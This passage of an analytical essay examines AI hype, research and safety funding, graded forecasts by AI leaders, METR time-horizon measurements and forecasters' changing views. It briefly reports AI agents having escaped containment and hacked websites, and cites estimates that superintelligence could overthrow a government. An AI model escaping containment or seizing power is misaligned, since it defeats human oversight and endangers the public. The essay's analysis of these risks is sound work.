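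AI may also narrow the sciences that use it. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues examined 41 million scientific papers and reported in *Nature* in 2026 that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but as a group covered a range of topics nearly 5 percent smaller. They seem to have concentrated on questions with plenty of existing data. The study can't show that AI caused these differences, since ambitious scientists in popular fields may also be quicker to adopt it. If it did, a programme like Genesis could lead to more discoveries but less variety among them.

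### Relabelling work to win grants

Galanos interviewed 25 British AI specialists, mainly between 2017 and 2019. They said that hype could harm their research because it led people to expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Yet many admitted making slightly exaggerated promises to convince funders, and some tailored their interests and proposals to government strategies. These admissions are credible because people rarely confess to this without reason, but 25 interviews can't show how common the practice is.

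Researchers have also relabelled work to avoid the term AI. The Alvey programme funded AI as "intelligent knowledge-based systems", partly because the Lighthill report had made the older term unpopular. Counting only projects labelled "AI" would understate how much AI research Britain did in the 1980s, though the same method may well overstate the amount now.

The Genesis competition gave American scientists a strong financial incentive to propose AI research, and the Department of Energy says it drew the largest response to any funding opportunity in the department's history. Many applicants no doubt had good uses for AI, but others may have applied because other grants were disappearing. Tech Policy Press' *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* contrasts the competition with falling NSF funding and quotes an expert who thinks the country needs both kinds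 of funding.

Klein (2026), in *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*, gives examples of how scientists might add AI to a proposal without changing its scientific question. A scientist who studies corrosion adds a program to predict it, and a nuclear physicist adds AI to the analysis of detector data. Klein calls this "AI-washing" but doesn't consider it dishonest, because the tools often help. The examples are plausible but unsourced, and the company that published them on its website sells help with grant applications, so it benefits if scientists feel anxious about funding.

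Klein also thought the six-week deadline would favour national laboratories that already worked with the department. This was at most partly right, since laboratories led 87 of the 278 winning projects and AIP counts 142 universities among the participants. We don't know how many university scientists didn't apply because of the deadline.

Government departments relabel work too. On 8 October 2026, nine days after Trump renamed AI, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) presented its latest grants as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". The competition that produced the first awards had opened in March under the old name. A search of federal records for "super intelligence" would show an apparent surge in new research in October, largely because the terminology had changed.

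### Money for safety research

If warnings about superintelligence attract research money, the increase should appear first in the budgets of people who already take those warnings seriously. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of research on making advanced AI safe. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Figures that have circulated elsewhere are much lower, at $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025, perhaps because they cover fewer kinds of grants.

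Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says its total giving rose by over 50 percent that year. Its AI safety commitments more than doubled, which reflects a shift towards AI as well as the organisation's overall growth.

Other funders appear to be following. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a compilation of rough estimates, projects that Longview Philanthropy's AI safety giving will rise from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation's from nothing to $250 million. The total for all listed funders would rise from about $550 million to nearly $1.8 billion, though this counts some grants twice because funders give to each other. The estimate for Coefficient's 2025 giving, $400 million, is somewhat above Coefficient's own figure, so the bulletin's other estimates may be off by similar amounts.

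Most of these totals are also commitments rather than spending. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments to FAR.AI from several funders, including Coefficient, so adding its total to Coefficient's would count some of the money twice.

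Coefficient attributes its urgency mainly to advances in AI. Its head of AI grantmaking cites rapid progress in AI capabilities, agents that write software, AI companies' revenue growth, personal experience of using the models, and experts who now expect transformative AI sooner. The account doesn't mention any open letter or essay, and Amodei's September essay came too late to have prompted the $352 million that Coefficient committed in August.

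Safety funding and public warnings about AI have both risen, but not all of the funding was a response to the warnings. Coefficient gave the Center for AI Safety more than $5 million in 2022, the year before the centre published its statement on extinction. The funder already believed that AI was dangerous, and the organisation it paid then persuaded others.

The boom in AI also helps to pay for research into its dangers. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors, was an early investor in Anthropic. Coefficient says it is expanding now partly because it expects a wave of new philanthropic money and wants organisations to be ready to use it. Some of that money might disappear if AI shares collapsed, even with the danger unchanged.

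Governments have spent much less. Britain's institute received an initial £100 million, then about £66 million a year. Congress provided $10 million for the American institute in 2024, and the Biden administration sought nearly $50 million for the following year. The Trump administration removed "safety" from the American institute's name in 2025. The institute's director resigned in July 2026 after three months, AIP reports. For 2027, the administration proposed taking $115 million from the main research account of NIST, the standards agency that runs the institute, according to APS News.

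Even $1 billion a year is small compared with spending on building AI. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon alone spent $1 billion on capital projects roughly every three days.

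## How the claims compare with what happened

People who funded AI research in 2024 or 2025 because an executive had predicted rapid progress can now check some of those predictions. Several predictions about AI's capabilities have come true on time. Predictions about how quickly AI would change ordinary companies have been less accurate, as have claims that progress had stalled.

### Fifteen dated claims

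The table covers public claims since 2022 by leaders of AI companies, a senior official and well-known doubters. To be included, a claim had to name a date or be specific enough for later events to contradict it. This rule excludes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's famous March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Most people would now call the title wrong, but it is hard to say how much progress would have refuted it.

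The other doubters include Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist; François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle test; Daron Acemoglu, an economist; and Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback. "Early" means the event came sooner than the speaker thought likely.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | March 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | It was not | Wrong |
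| Sam Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence is possible in "a few thousand days" | Not yet, but 3,000 days end in December 2032 | Still open |
| Sam Altman | January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Agents arrived, but most firms reported no effect on productivity | Late |
| Dario Amodei | January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, most likely in 2026 or 2027 | Superb at many checkable tasks, weaker at judgement | Still open |
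| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | About 80% at Anthropic by May 2026 | Late |
| Ursula von der Leyen | May 2025 | AI will approach human reasoning in 2026 | AI solved famous open problems in mathematics | On time |
| Sam Altman | June 2025 | Systems that find new insights will probably arrive in 2026 | The same results in mathematics | On time |
| Elon Musk | August 2025 | Grok 5 will be out by the end of the year | Still awaited in November 2026 | Late |
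| Sam Altman | October 2025 | OpenAI will have an automated research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI reported that it had one | On time |
| Yann LeCun | January 2022 | A model trained only on text will never learn that pushing a table moves the object on it | Chatbots answered such questions by early 2023 | Wrong |
| Paul Christiano | February 2022 | 8% chance that AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025 | Early |
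| Bill Gates | October 2023 | The technology behind GPT has reached a plateau | Later models far surpassed GPT-4 | Wrong |
| François Chollet's ARC Prize | June 2024 | Progress towards AGI has stalled | An OpenAI model scored 87.5% on Chollet's own test that December | Wrong |
| Daron Acemoglu | May 2024 | AI will raise American productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years | The ten years end in 2034 | Still open |
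| Gary Marcus | January 2025 | There will be no AGI in 2025 | There was none by the usual definitions | Right |

These verdicts don't give a reliable success rate, because people remember bold claims better than dull ones, especially those that failed badly or came true against expectations. A fairer test would collect claims before anyone knew the outcome, as AI Forecast Ledger and other sites that archive and grade forecasts have begun to do.

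### Verdicts that depend on definitions

Amodei's forecast about code was supposed to come true by September 2025. *Anthropic admite* (iMasters, 2026) puts Claude's share of Anthropic's production code in single digits in February 2025, when the company released its coding tool. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) puts it at 80 percent by spring 2026. The forecast, which extended beyond Anthropic, was therefore at least eight months late even for his own company. But someone who believed him in March 2025 would have been much closer to the truth than someone who expected the share to stay the same.

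Writing code is also only part of the job. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led just over 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

OpenAI set itself the goal of building an AI research intern, defined the term and judged whether it had succeeded. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, the company published more detailed figures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks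 in one category. These figures are compatible with OpenAI's claim, since an intern who finished fewer than half of such tasks alone might still be useful, but they also show how imprecise the term "intern" is.

Von der Leyen's forecast has held up better than seemed likely when more than 200 scientists asked her to retract it. The word "approach" sets a low standard, and AI has met it in mathematics. The scientists objected partly because she relied on company executives who had something to sell. That objection is still fair, even though the executives turned out to be roughly right.

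### How METR measures progress

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people rather than how long the model can keep working.

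To find the horizon, METR's original method fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β measures how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. A model with a horizon of 8 hours and a β of 0.6 would have at least an 80 percent chance of success only on tasks of about 1.6 hours or less, so a long horizon doesn't mean that people can rely on the model to do a day's work unsupervised.

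In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10).

Good forecasters were not sure growth would be so fast. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of 135 days for 2025, compared with about 210 days historically, and saw no very large jumps. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year but predicted it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. The pace had not dropped by November, though the prediction could still come true.

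A forecaster can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead. The January forecast now looks better than the revised one. Getting from 27 hours to 100 takes nearly two doublings, or almost seven months at the November pace. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

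### How far to trust the time horizons

The growth rate is more reliable than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

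Multiplying the time horizon by the same amount doesn't always represent the same progress, either. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive than it looks, and the recent growth more impressive.

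A more serious doubt is whether tidy tasks represent real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted models' scores on an index of many benchmarks into METR-style horizons, then compared them with figures on agents' performance inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October.

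These ratios probably overstate the difference in ability. Researchers give agents some tasks that are badly described or impossible, and an 80 percent standard is very sensitive to them. If a quarter of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 80 percent at any task length. Still, Naam's data are a good reason not to take "27 hours" to mean that a model can do three days of anyone's job.

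METR found a similar pattern. Its researchers asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures on which progress sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train a model on millions of attempts.

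By the neutral definition, METR's graph has itself become hype. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites a Google DeepMind engineer who thought that many people had first encountered the argument for AI's importance through this benchmark. People have shared the graph widely to argue that AI may soon replace much office work. Even if the graph is sound, that claim goes well beyond what METR measured.

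### Mathematics in 2026

Doubters have been more wrong about mathematics than about any other field. Patel recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems from a school competition in 2024. They won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. OpenAI also released hundreds of other results, many on questions that leading mathematicians had worked on for decades.

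These results are also publicity. Patel describes them as "side quests" that companies use to hype up future models. The motive for publishing a proof doesn't affect whether it is valid, so this is a clear case of hype that is true.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. The mathematician Daniel Litt's *The End of Mathematics* (2026) imagines, but does not predict, a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics and the subject still stalls. Both Ord and Litt distinguish producing proofs from understanding mathematics. That distinction matters for the future of the subject, but anyone who said that AI would not produce the proofs was still wrong.

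Doubters, like promoters of AGI, can change the test when events go against them. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even the most sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents escaped containment and hacked websites, and when AI solved the Clay problems. Both have now happened, and Aaronson complains that some people respond by naming a new test and denying that they ever proposed the old one.

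### American and Chinese models

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt said that the United States was two or three years ahead of China in AI. Eight months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The Chinese government had also been too optimistic. In its 2017 plan, it set a target of matching the most advanced countries by 2020, but Chinese companies' best models came close only around 2025. It is too early to judge the plan's final target, which is to lead the world by 2030.

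In late October 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, a score of 55. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* reports that this put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53, and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. By late November newer American models held the top three places.

Many Americans' belief that China leads in AI was therefore wrong about chatbots, but China trailed by less than politicians who promise unchallenged dominance might like. Companies' claims to have the best model are often true when they make them, but not for long. A government that chose a supplier or a policy based on who led in October would have had reason to reconsider in November.

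### What executives report about productivity

The effect on ordinary companies has been much slower to appear. In February 2026 Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported that it had no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week on average, counting those who never used it. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, a useful gain but far smaller than the change Altman had described for 2025.

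The accounting firm PwC found much the same in its survey of chief executives that January. Fifty-six percent said AI had neither raised their revenue nor lowered their costs.

Executives' impressions may be wrong. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, with AI allowed on some and forbidden on the rest. They thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tasks took them 19 percent longer with it. The trial used the tools of early 2025, and both surveys came before most of the models of 2026, so none of this evidence shows how today's AI affects companies.

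Even very capable AI can have a modest effect on a whole job. Suppose AI makes half of someone's work ten times as fast and doesn't change the other half. Work that took 10 hours now takes 5.5, so the person is 1.8 times as fast. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents do three days of work for each day its human researchers do. OpenAI cautions that its research probably won't speed up as much as such figures suggest, because people still choose what to work on and judge the results. Most companies also have to buy the software, reorganise their work around it and find its mistakes themselves.

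This delay makes accusations of AI washing harder to judge. A manager who announced an AI project in 2024 and had no results a year later may have been exaggerating, or may have believed Altman's timeline.

### Forecasters who changed their minds

Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, he said he now expected AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he recalls having spent a year and a half arguing that models' inability to learn on the job made them less productive.

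Patel changed his mind largely because of mathematics. He argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics that AI does best. Developers mainly care whether a new method makes training cheaper or a model smarter, and they can test that directly without a deep theory of why it works. A system that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore speed up AI research a great deal. The argument is weak on the cost of testing, because a computer can check a proof quickly, but finding out whether an idea improves the largest models may take a long and expensive training run.

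He also relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's estimate is better evidence than a chief executive's forecast because METR had no product to sell. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can only partly check the conclusion.

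Mowshowitz notes that this acceleration is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. Naam compares the same scenario with internal company data and concludes that it overestimates the length of real tasks more than a hundredfold. Both can be true if AI speeds up research mainly by doing enormous numbers of short tasks.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has seen the same results but expects a longer wait. In a discussion recorded in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of AI setting off an intelligence explosion within three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put the chance of an explosion above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself without more computing power and new data.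 Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that it can.

Neither Erdil nor Kokotajlo will be simply right or wrong in 2029, because each gave a probability. Suppose someone trusts them equally today and takes the chance of an explosion to be 20 percent according to Erdil and 50 percent according to Kokotajlo. If no explosion happens, that person should put about 62 percent of their trust in Erdil (0.8 ÷ 1.3). If one does, they should put about 71 percent in Kokotajlo (0.5 ÷ 0.7). Erdil has also made predictions that will be easier to score, including that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

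Christiano, who once gave AI an 8 percent chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, is now among the most alarmed. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, without a slowdown, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Such revisions become news themselves. On 19 November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) told readers of Defense One, a site for people who work in national security, that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the next year. Some of those readers advise on budgets, so an honest change of mind can raise expectations in government much as a sales pitch can.

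### Accurate claims and influential ones

In these cases, a claim's accuracy didn't determine its effect on policy. The warning that Japan would take over computing was wrong, yet it helped to launch research programmes that cost far more than Japan's. James Lighthill was right that the AI methods of 1973 wouldn't scale, and British funding fell after his report. Von der Leyen's forecast held up well, but the European plan for AI was already public when she made it. Musk's prediction for 2025 was wrong, and no law or budget is known to have depended on it.

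Checking a claim against later events can show whether the people who acted on it had good information, but not whether the claim changed a decision. People who believed in 2024 that AI would soon solve hard, well-defined problems predicted the next two years better than those who believed that progress had stalled, but those who expected companies to become much more productive by 2025 were mistaken.

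A decision can also be sensible if the claim behind it fails. If Christiano is right that the chance is one in three, superintelligence probably won't be able to overthrow anyone by November 2027, and a government that spends the year preparing will look as though it fell for hype. It would look the same if the chance were one in a thousand, so a fair judgement has to consider the evidence officials had when they decided.

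When a prediction about AI comes true later than expected, an investor can suffer much more than a legislator. Suppose a company buys chips that will be useful for six years, expecting customers in 2026 who don't arrive until 2028. It has lost a third of the chips' working life, and it may have borrowed the money to buy them. A parliament that passed a safety law for the same date would just have two more years to improve it.
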